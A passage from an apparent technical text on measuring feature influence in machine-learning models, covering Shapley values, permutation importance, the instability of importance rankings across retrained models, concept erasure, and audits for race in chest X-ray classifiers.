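These measures give different results for a model that multiplies two inputs. Let $f = ab$, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nearly equal in every record. The partial dependence at $a = v$ is $v/2$, a straight line, because the procedure pairs every value of $a$ with the average $b$ of one half. The accumulated local effect is $v^2/2$, because $b$ is close to $v$ in records where $a$ is, so equal steps in $a$ add more to the output as $v$ increases. The average output among real records with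 $a = v$ is $v^2$, twice the accumulated local effect, because it also includes the effect of $b$ rising with $a$.

A yes-or-no feature like the insurer's X has no small steps, and both methods give the same jump of 110.

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It is the drop in accuracy when the model runs on data in which that feature's column has been shuffled. Measuring accuracy requires the true outcomes as well as the model's inputs.

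The insurer's root-mean-square pricing error is 40. Shuffling X raises it to about 87, and shuffling D leaves it at 40. These results match the earlier ones, but partly by luck. Suppose an insurer adds 30 to the price of everyone whose surname begins with a vowel, and surnames have nothing to do with claims. Shuffling the surnames changes which customers are charged the extra 30, but the error stays the same. Permutation importance would therefore be about zero for a feature that costs some customers 30 each, and a compliance officer who relied on it could miss a barred factor.

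Correlated inputs cause a different distortion. Suppose the insurer's data also held an exact copy of X, and the model gave X and the copy a weight of 55 each. Every customer would pay the same price as before. But shuffling one of the two would raise the error only to about 56, because the other would still carry half the signal. Measured in squared error, each would have a quarter of the importance that X had alone, so their importances would add up to only half of the original.

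### Shapley values

When features interact, the effect of changing one of them depends on the values of the others. Shapley values deal with this by averaging. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. In the version for models, the features are the players and the prediction is the gain. Start from the average prediction, reveal the case's features one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected output. Then average over every order in which someone could reveal them. With $N$ the set of all $n$ features, the value of feature $j$ is

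$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values over many cases.

With 20 features there are more than a million subsets $S$, so software usually samples the orders or uses the structure of the model. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give the Shapley value of feature $j$ as $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. This formula holds for the version of Shapley values that changes inputs independently.

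Defining $v(S)$ is difficult because most models can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. *Interventional* Shapley values fill them in from randomly chosen records, regardless of the known features, while *conditional* Shapley values use only records that match the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the two give the same results in general only if the features are independent of one another.

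For the customer with X = 1 and D = 1, the expected prices are as follows.

| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 175 | 175 |
| X = 1 | 230 | 230 |
| D = 1 | 175 | 208 |
| X = 1 and D = 1 | 230 | 230 |

The columns differ in one cell, where only D = 1 is known. The interventional version draws X from all customers, half of whom have X, which gives 175. The conditional version draws X from customers with D, 80% of whom have X, which gives 0.8 × 230 + 0.2 × 120 = 208.

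There are only two orders to average. In the interventional version,

$$\phi_X = \tfrac12\big[(230-175) + (230-175)\big] = 55, \qquad \phi_D = \tfrac12\big[(175-175) + (230-230)\big] = 0.$$

In the conditional version,

$$\phi_X = \tfrac12\big[(230-175) + (230-208)\big] = 38.5, \qquad \phi_D = \tfrac12\big[(208-175) + (230-230)\big] = 16.5.$$

Both pairs add up to 55, the amount by which this customer's price exceeds the average. The conditional version gives D 30% of that, although D has no effect on the price. If X and D always coincided, it would give them 27.5 each.

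Changing X from 1 to 0 moved the price by 110, but X gets at most 55 here because the comparison is with an average customer, whose X is 0.5. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes comparing with one chosen case instead. If that case is a customer with X = 0 and D = 0, X gets the full 110. A lender that uses Shapley values for rejection notices also has to choose a baseline to compare applicants with.

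### The case for each version

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values because they break a rule called *Dummy*, under which a feature that never affects the output gets zero. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. Only three of the ten features had nonzero weights in the model, but the other seven also got nonzero conditional values. They warn that in a fairness review, this could lead someone to conclude that a model is sensitive to a factor it doesn't use. The insurer's auditor would make this mistake if they read the 16.5 as a sign that D is in the formula.

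*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing a customer's real traits from the numbers entered into the program. Anyone can change one input without changing the others, so an interventional value is a causal effect on the program, and computing it requires no model of how the real traits affect each other. SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular, was defined using conditional averages, but these were hard to compute, so in practice it used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to dissuade people from trying to improve the approximation by bringing it closer to the conditional averages.

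The argument for conditional values is based on the scientist's purpose, as in Chen and colleagues' leukaemia experiment. If two genes are correlated and a model uses only one, the biologist would want both on the list of genes to test in the laboratory, and conditional values include both. They also avoid running the model on records that couldn't exist.

However, conditional Shapley values require conditional averages that are difficult to estimate, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as their disadvantage. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate, which averages over the records that exactly match the fixed values, can fail badly. If every number in a patient's record is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient, and all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. Averaging over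 similar patients helps, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional values could help to detect bias, since a model can depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developer left out. The insurer's numbers show why this needs care. The 16.5 depends only on the price formula and on how often X and D occur together. Costs don't enter into it. If D had no effect on cost and X really did add 110, the insurer would arrive at the same formula, and D would still get 16.5. So the figure can't distinguish a model that uses X as a stand-in for D from one that uses X for its own sake. (Measures designed for proxies need data on the outcome or a causal account of it.)

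*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise that treats correlated inputs according to why they are correlated. The method gives the interventional values if a common cause produces both inputs, and the conditional values if the inputs influence each other. For the insurer, D gets 16.5 if having D makes people more likely to have X, and 0 if X leads to D or if something else leads to both. The method is attractive when the causal structure is known, but scientists often use a model because that structure is unknown.

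### Models that someone can read directly

A developer can avoid much of this work by choosing a simpler kind of model at the start. In an *additive model*, the prediction is a sum of separate terms:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j s_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

Each $s_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $s_{jk}$ is a surface for a selected pair of features. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the odds. Explainable Boosting Machines, a common type of this model, learn the curves by adding many small decision trees. The curve for age, together with any surface that includes age, shows how age affects the prediction. Doctors who read such curves in a pneumonia model found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, a surprising result caused by how hospitals treated those patients.

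The curves are exact rather than estimated, but there can be a lot to read. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted more than 12,000 "inspection units", roughly the number of conditions a reviewer would have to check to audit the whole model, in an Explainable Boosting Machine trained on 30 features of breast tumours. This figure overstates the practical burden, because a person looking at 30 plotted curves doesn't check every step in them, and Krishnamoorthy was promoting a rival method with fewer units. A more serious limitation is that the software automatically finds interactions only between pairs of features. If risk depends jointly on the size, outline and texture of a cell nucleus, the model will miss this unless someone specifies that combination.

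The insurer's formula, 120 + 110X, is already an additive model, so being readable does not prevent a model from using proxies. Also, if two features carry nearly the same information, the training algorithm can move weight from one feature's curve to the other's without changing the predictions much. A curve for income then describes this model, but a different curve might have fit the data about as well.

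### Combinations that never occur

Sen and colleagues describe a lender whose young applicants all have low incomes and whose older applicants all have high ones. A model that uses only income, one that uses only age, and one that uses both give nearly identical predictions for real applicants. But when a tester holds age fixed and varies income, the income model's output changes and the age model's doesn't.

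Training adjusts a model to fit the available records, and none of them describes a 19-year-old with an executive's salary. The model's output for such a person is therefore a by-product of the training algorithm. Every method that changes one input at a time relies on outputs like this, and so do interventional Shapley values, because they combine one person's age with another's income.

Sen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose some region of the input space contains at most a share ε of real cases, and altering a feature moves a share γ of cases into it from outside. Then for any model, there is another that disagrees with it on at most ε of real cases and in which the feature has an influence of at least γ/2. There is also a model this close to the original in which the influence is at most 1 − γ/2. These bounds are loose, and the example of age and income makes the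 point more forcefully. With γ at 60%, the theorem guarantees a model with an influence of at least 0.3 and a model with an influence of at most 0.7, but a single model could meet both conditions.

A ban on age as an input forbids one of these models and allows the other, although the two treat nearly every real applicant alike. The test correctly identifies which inputs a model uses, but its result has little bearing on how the lender treats its actual applicants.

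The proposed remedy is to collect labels for the missing cases. An auditor picks a feature whose influence looks suspicious, an expert labels invented cases in which only that feature varies, and the developer adds them to the training data. A second theorem supports this approach. If two models disagree on at most a share ε₁ of real cases and ε₂ of altered ones, the feature's influence differs between the models by at most ε₁ + ε₂. In experiments, the procedure moved the influences toward those of the labeller without reducing accuracy on real data. But the labeller was a trained model, and a human expert might be unable to label some invented cases, such as whether a teenager with a large salary would repay a loan.

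Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, avoid invented cases by treating each input like a medical treatment and estimating its effect on the output from recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. This could help an auditor who has a lender's logs but isn't allowed to run its model. Hidden common causes are usually a concern when estimating treatment effects, but much less of one if the log contains every input, because nothing else can affect the output. The method also requires every value of the input to have some chance of occurring with every combination of the other inputs. If no young applicant in the log has a high income, the auditor can't learn from it how the model would treat one.

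### Retraining can change the ranking

Sen and colleagues' three lending models are hypothetical, but anyone who retrains a model with a new random seed is running a version of the same experiment. (The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training.) Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if two features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can have all three of the following properties:

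- It is *faithful*: it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance.
- It is *stable*: the same ranking holds for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is *complete*: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, training must be able to produce one model in which j matters more and another in which k does. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j, and a stable ranking then puts j first for every model. But k matters more in some models, so the ranking isn't faithful to those. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean proof language, and the core theorem needs no other assumption.

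Almost all of the content is therefore in the assumption, so the main practical question is how often it holds. The assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data, training involves some randomness, and the algorithm has no built-in preference between them. It fails if the features are uncorrelated or if training always produces the same model. Correlated features must also be about equally useful for the assumption to hold.

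Gradient boosting, a popular method, can produce these reversals because it adds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree happens to use income, less error is left for a close correlate of income to explain, so income ends up with the higher importance. With another seed, the first tree might have used the correlate instead. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the importance of the feature used first and that of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.9 this is about 5.3, but the ratios they measured ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth. Random forests, which train their trees separately, should spread importance almost evenly between the two features.

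Rankings of the inputs by importance were compared across 50 boosted models trained on a standard breast cancer dataset. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Average area and average number of concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one is clearly more useful. About 37% of all pairs were unstable, meaning their order reversed more than 10% of the time. That share fell to 23% when every model was tested on the same patients, so part of the instability came from changing the test data. For small neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.

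They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair in 68% of them. They call this a conservative lower bound, which seems doubtful. By their own calculation, a pair that truly reverses 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable in a sample of 20 models. A dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably have at least one that looked unstable by chance. That may also help explain why the share was 93% among datasets with 20 or more features.

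### The credit example and what it means for audits

Caraker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, income could rank as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. A rejected applicant would then read "insufficient income" or "excessive debt" depending on the random seed.

This is an illustration, and their measurements on credit data are mixed. In synthetic data where income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the two swapped places in 8% of cases. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. In a German dataset, job type and telephone ownership swapped 40% of the time, but neither was among the four most important features, so few rejection notices would have mentioned them. The worst result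 came from a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, where 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 retrained models.

A further theorem applies this to audits in which the auditor objects if a stand-in for a protected trait ranks above an acceptable feature. If the two features are collinear and similarly important, the auditor will object about half the time over many training runs. Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits for proxy discrimination that use Shapley values from a single model are "provably unreliable" under collinearity.

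That claim is too strong for an audit of one model. The two auditors in their scenario reach opposite conclusions because they are examining different models. If both examine the model the lender uses, they should get nearly the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues' control experiment supports this. When they explained one fixed neural network 20 times with fresh random samples, 11% of pairs were unstable, or 4% with larger samples, compared with 87% across retrained networks. An auditor also may not need a ranking at all. If zip code moves a lender's score by 20 points, it hardly matters to the audit whether income moves the score by 19 or 21.

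The theorem undermines two common practices. One is approving a whole training procedure after auditing a single run, when the lender will retrain the model every few months. The other is relying on the ranking of features by influence. California's car insurance rule and US rejection notices both depend on such a ranking. An insurer with correlated factors could meet the California requirement one year and fail it the next without deciding to change anything, unless the state's prescribed calculation prevents this.

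### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. Train $M$ models that differ only in their seeds, compute each feature's importance in every model, and average:

$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_i).$$

Then compare pairs of features. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between two features and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, compute

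$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. A lender might then say that income and the debt ratio are jointly the main risk factors. The lender's deployed model and its predictions don't change.

Averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals between correlated features to below 1% in one experiment on synthetic data and to 3–4% in another. The perimeter and area of the breast cancer nuclei still swapped places 29.8% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no swaps with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one possible average and no other to compare it with. Their formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed to reduce the reversal rate for this pair to 5%.

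Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't solve the problem either. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility still applies if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure. It is less clear how different the effects must be before the ranking becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, one of their tables gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives zero. They also concede that the software they used doesn't exactly compute conditional Shapley values.

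An average over retrained models is close to what a scientist wants, since a pattern that vanishes with a new seed is a poor basis for an experiment. But it can give the wrong answer to a question about one deployed model. Lasso regression, for example, tends to keep one of two correlated features and give the other a weight of zero. If the lender's model kept salary and dropped bonus, while half of the retrained models did the reverse, the two features would tie in the average. Telling an applicant that bonus contributed to the rejection would then be false, which is the same error as giving D a value of 16.5.

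Even when two features have a clear order on average, the lender's deployed model may well have the opposite order. According to Caraker and colleagues' formula, the share of single models with the opposite order is roughly $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a pair that just passes the test with 25 models, this share is about 35%. Caraker and colleagues partly accept this point, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own Shapley values, with a warning about instability, next to the average.

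A lender could score each applicant with the mean of the scores from all 25 models, and the averaged explanation would then describe the model that made the decision. Interventional Shapley values are linear, so if every model uses the same background records, the values for the combined score are exactly the average of the 25 sets of values. This holds for signed values for a single applicant, but not for the absolute values that Caraker and colleagues average. Training and running the combined model would take 25 times as much computation, and the lender would have to validate a new model.

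### Choosing a method

The table matches common questions to methods.

| What someone needs to know | Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would this decision change if this input changed? | Change the input and run the model again | The altered case may be unrealistic, and other cases may respond differently |
| How does the output vary across the range of an input? | Partial dependence, or accumulated local effects if the input has strong correlates | Opposite effects in different groups can cancel out |
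| Does the model need this input to be accurate? | Permutation importance | It misses influence that doesn't affect accuracy, and near-copies of a feature make one another look unimportant |
| How much did each input contribute to this prediction? | Interventional Shapley values, with a stated baseline | They depend partly on how the model behaves on combinations that never occur |
| Which measured variables are worth investigating? | Conditional Shapley values | They credit inputs that the model doesn't use, and they are hard to estimate |
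| Which features matter to models trained this way? | Importance averaged over retrained models, with ties | The deployed model may differ from the average |
| Can reviewers inspect the whole model before anyone uses it? | An additive model | It may miss complex interactions, and weight can shift between correlated features |

A sensible first step is to compute the correlations among the inputs. Caraker and colleagues look for pairs with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. If there are none, the choice between interventional and conditional values will usually matter little. If some inputs are tightly correlated, such as six monthly credit card bills, it often makes sense to change them together and report one influence for the group. This avoids dividing credit among features that are barely distinguishable in the data. Grouping is unsuitable if one member is barred and the others are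 permitted, because the auditor then needs to know how the influence is divided among them.

Whoever publishes the result should also say how they got it, because the result can depend on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Its checklist for such studies has ten items, of which the baseline and the treatment of unknown features are essential for Shapley values. A reader who sees only that D's Shapley value is 16.5 can't tell whether D is in the model.

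## Measuring the influence of a factor hidden in images, text or sequences

The insurer's auditor could change D from 1 to 0 because D had its own column. A chest X-ray has only pixels, with no column for race, and a doctor's note may reveal a patient's race without naming it. To measure the influence of such a factor, a tester has to edit either the input or the intermediate numbers that the model computes from it. Most disputes about the results arise because either kind of edit can change more than the tester intended.

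### Pairs of inputs that differ in one factor

Text is the easiest kind of input to edit. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Gender therefore had a large influence on the answer.

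The same method works for other sequences. A biologist can replace the amino acids of a suspected motif in a protein, run the model again and compare the two predictions. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, distinguishes the effect of such a change on one input from its average effect over a dataset. As with partial dependence, the average can be near zero when large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

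The tester still has to decide what else should change. *LIBERTy* starts from a causal diagram of the concepts in a text and carries each change through to the concepts that depend on it. In a job application, a different degree might also mean a different previous job, and editing only the degree measures a different influence from changing both. The same choice came up earlier, between raising a person's weight alone and raising it together with their waist measurement.

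Redundant clues can also hide a factor's influence. If a note uses the word "she" and also mentions a pregnancy, deleting either one leaves the patient's sex obvious, so each deletion may seem to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts like these. A pair also tests only the clue that the tester edited. A model that gives the same answer whether a note says "white" or "African-American" may still respond to a neighbourhood or a surname.

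### Generated image edits

An X-ray can't be changed by retyping a value, so researchers train image generators to produce an altered copy. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test with a deliberately planted shortcut. Radiographers take chest X-rays from behind the patient or from the front, and the two views look different. The researchers built training sets in which the view predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to a degree they controlled. They trained a classifier on each set, used a generator to change the view in test images, and counted how often the diagnosis changed. They also ran the classifier on control images, which matter because a generator can leave traces in any image it makes.

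As the planted shortcut got stronger, the classifier's accuracy on the edited images fell toward chance. Its accuracy on the original images declined more slowly, so a hospital that tested it only on those would have underestimated how much it relied on the view.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that adds signs of disease to a real X-ray and keeps the rest of the picture. Radiologists examined the edited images before the researchers relied on them. (Training on such images can also reduce a model's use of shortcuts.)

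Race is much harder to edit than the view or a disease. Radiologists can check whether an edited image shows an effusion, but they can't see race in an X-ray, so they can't check whether an edit changed it. A generator also learns from whatever differs between the groups in its training images. If Black patients in those images are younger on average, an edit toward "Black" will probably make the patient look younger too.

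### Probes and concept directions

The alternative is to work with the model's internal state. At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, which we can call $h$. A probe is usually a simple formula fitted to many such lists:

$$p(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $z$ is the factor, the weights $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the probe to labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case with the factor higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

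A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the factor, for reasons given earlier. A low one can be more informative because, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out, a model can treat two groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Across eleven combinations of medical dataset and protected attribute, classifiers trained to identify the groups had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986. If a classifier trained to identify groups does little better than guessing, a disease model has little group information to use.

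The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of internal states, and moving $h$ along it makes the factor look more present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into a measure of influence called TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier separates the internal states of the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector $v$. If $g$ is the part of the network that turns $h$ into a raw score for "zebra", the sensitivity of image $x$ to stripes is

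$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the internal state moves a little way toward "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Even a set of random pictures produces some vector, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. By this test, stripes mattered for zebras and red mattered for fire engines in two widely used networks, as expected.

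The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes, which makes it a poor fit for an audit. In the last layer of a typical classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so $S(x)$ is the same for every image. The TCAV score must then be 0 or 1, however weak the effect (if $S$ is zero, the score is not meaningful). An auditor would do better to report the sensitivities themselves.

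Correlated concepts are a bigger problem. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an experiment in which the concept vectors for the two pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator toward "necktie" also added facial hair. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that a TCAV score for one concept will include the effect of any concept entangled with it. The same could easily happen with race. Black patients in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, are on average five to eight years younger than the others. A vector for "Black" fitted to those images would probably point partly toward "young", so its TCAV score could partly reflect a disease model's legitimate use of age.

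### Removing a direction and running the model again

If a model uses a factor, erasing the factor from its internal state should change its output. The simplest way to erase a direction $w$ is to subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The tester then feeds $\tilde h$ to the remaining layers and compares the outputs. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). One projection rarely removes all the information about the factor, so they trained a new probe on the projected representations, projected again, and repeated.

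Erasing part of a model's internal state can harm it for reasons unrelated to the factor. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists two controls for this. The damage should exceed what the model suffers after losing the same amount of random information, and putting the factor back should restore most of its performance. The paper also proposes replacing repeated projection with methods that remove less. One of them, *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change that gives both groups the same average internal state. For a yes-or-no factor whose value $z$ the tester knows for every case, the formula is

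$$\tilde h = h - \delta\,(z - \bar z),$$

where δ is the difference between the two groups' average states and $\bar z$ is the average of $z$. Another version works without knowing $z$. After either one, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the method.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this kind of test assumes the eraser can remove the factor without removing anything else. A small example shows how that assumption fails when the factor is associated with what the model is supposed to predict.

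Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a tube, and 80% of those with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung. A network's internal state consists of two numbers: the first is 1 if the lung has collapsed, and the second is 1 if there is a tube. The network outputs only the first number, so it doesn't use the tube.

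Projecting out the second number leaves the output unchanged, which is the right result. But a new probe could still guess who has a tube from the first number, which encodes who has a collapsed lung. A tester who kept removing information until every probe failed would also delete the first number, lose the diagnosis, and wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the tube.

LEACE also goes wrong here. The average states of the two groups differ by 0.6 in the first number and by 1 in the second, so the formula subtracts 0.6 × (z − 0.5) from the first number.

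| Patient | Share of patients | Output before removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy lung, tube | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Healthy lung, no tube | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

The average output is now 0.5 for patients with and without a tube, as intended. But every output has changed, even though the network never used the tube. The gap between the two most common kinds of patient has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so a realistic amount of noise would cause misdiagnoses. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the output still reveals who has a tube, because it is 0.7 for those with one and 1.3 for those without.

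He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If a factor and a diagnosis are associated, no method can hide the factor from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis. In real X-rays, they could still detect chest tubes within each diagnosis after applying LEACE. Their alternative removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. In the example, that would delete the second number and leave the first alone, as a test of use requires. They designed it to protect patients' privacy, but it looks like the better choice for audits as well.

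### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists had generally assumed was impossible. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

Much of the study tries to explain how the networks recognise race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks still recognised race in patients with no disease, and after the researchers had removed the brightest pixels, which show bone. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with all of it, and they did better than guessing even when the image was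 shrunk to four pixels by four.

The networks discussed so far were trained to recognise race. A hospital's concern is that a network trained to find disease might also learn to detect race, and that this might affect its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues also froze the layers of disease models and trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer was able to do so, and according to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya's team concluded that disease models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

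Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with better controls, using 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They tested a disease model trained on all patients, one trained only on white patients, a network trained only on everyday photographs, and an untrained network with random weights. These are the AUROCs for identifying each group in CheXpert.

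| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned anything about race in X-rays, because its training included none, yet it scored the same as the disease models. So the probe was finding a signal that is present in the images and survives almost any processing, and its success is no evidence that disease training taught a network to detect race. A probe result reported without a control like this one omits the most important number, which is the score from a network that was never trained on that kind of image.

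They then looked for signs that the disease model used race. A network trained to predict disease, sex and race together was no better at detecting disease than one trained on disease alone, which suggests that race wasn't helpful. They also looked at the direction in which the disease model's internal states varied most, which separated sick patients from healthy ones. On test data rebalanced for race, age and disease rates, the racial groups had similar distributions along that direction, apart from one borderline difference.

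The model's final scores for pleural effusion were less reassuring. Even on the rebalanced CheXpert images, it detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in white patients, with fewer false alarms for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models use race, but they warn that their visual methods could miss weak associations. This reading is fair, because none of their tests altered the information about race inside a fixed model to see whether the diagnosis changed.

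### Later evidence on whether disease models use race

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, came closer. They ran 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images through six frozen image models, four trained on everyday images and two on biomedical ones, and trained linear classifiers on the models' internal states to detect ten findings. They then removed each of 24 patient characteristics from those states with a formula much like LEACE's, retrained the classifiers, and measured how far the AUROC fell.

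| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Black or white race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read but almost the least useful. Removing a characteristic this way tends to remove some of the disease signal too, so the tiny falls in performance for sex and race are fairly convincing evidence that linear classifiers don't need either one. The larger falls are harder to interpret. The strength of a characteristic's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in the falls, and the method itself probably produces part of that relationship. In the chest-tube example, too, a strong association is enough for removal to lower performance.

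The study has two other limits. First, a small neural network could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91 after the linear removal, so a nonlinear disease model could in principle have used that information. However, a nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking, with sex and race last of the five characteristics tested. Second, the study measured accuracy, which can stay the same while individual outputs change, as it did for the insurer that charged more for surnames beginning with a vowel.

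*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) shows why this second limit matters. It evaluated 117 chest X-ray models, and within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none had a significant racial difference in AUROC. But hospitals use a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and at a shared threshold the rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy images, respectively.

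One would expect this pattern if a model added a constant to every score in one group, but also if the groups differed in age or in how sick they were. Lotfinia and colleagues found it even with a randomly initialised image encoder, so it doesn't depend on anything an encoder learned about race. The classifier on top could still have used race, since Glocker and colleagues showed that some racial information passes through an encoder with random weights.

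Kim and colleagues report that disease AUROC still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and that removing race barely changed the gap. They present this as evidence that unequal performance doesn't come from the use of race. But 0.069 is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, and as Lotfinia and colleagues point out, this difference is above zero even when all groups do equally well. The groups' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Much of the gap may be chance, and if so, removing race could have done little to reduce it.

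Other researchers see more danger in encoding. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* presents it as a cause of unfair performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this by training a series of models that encode the characteristic more or less strongly and checking whether fairness changes with the strength of the encoding. This is a better test than a single probe, although training a model to encode less of one thing can change what else it learns. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that the same research team had earlier shown that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploit sex and race in brain scans. The evidence was an overlap between the image regions behind the diagnosis and those behind the demographic prediction, which is suggestive but not experimental.

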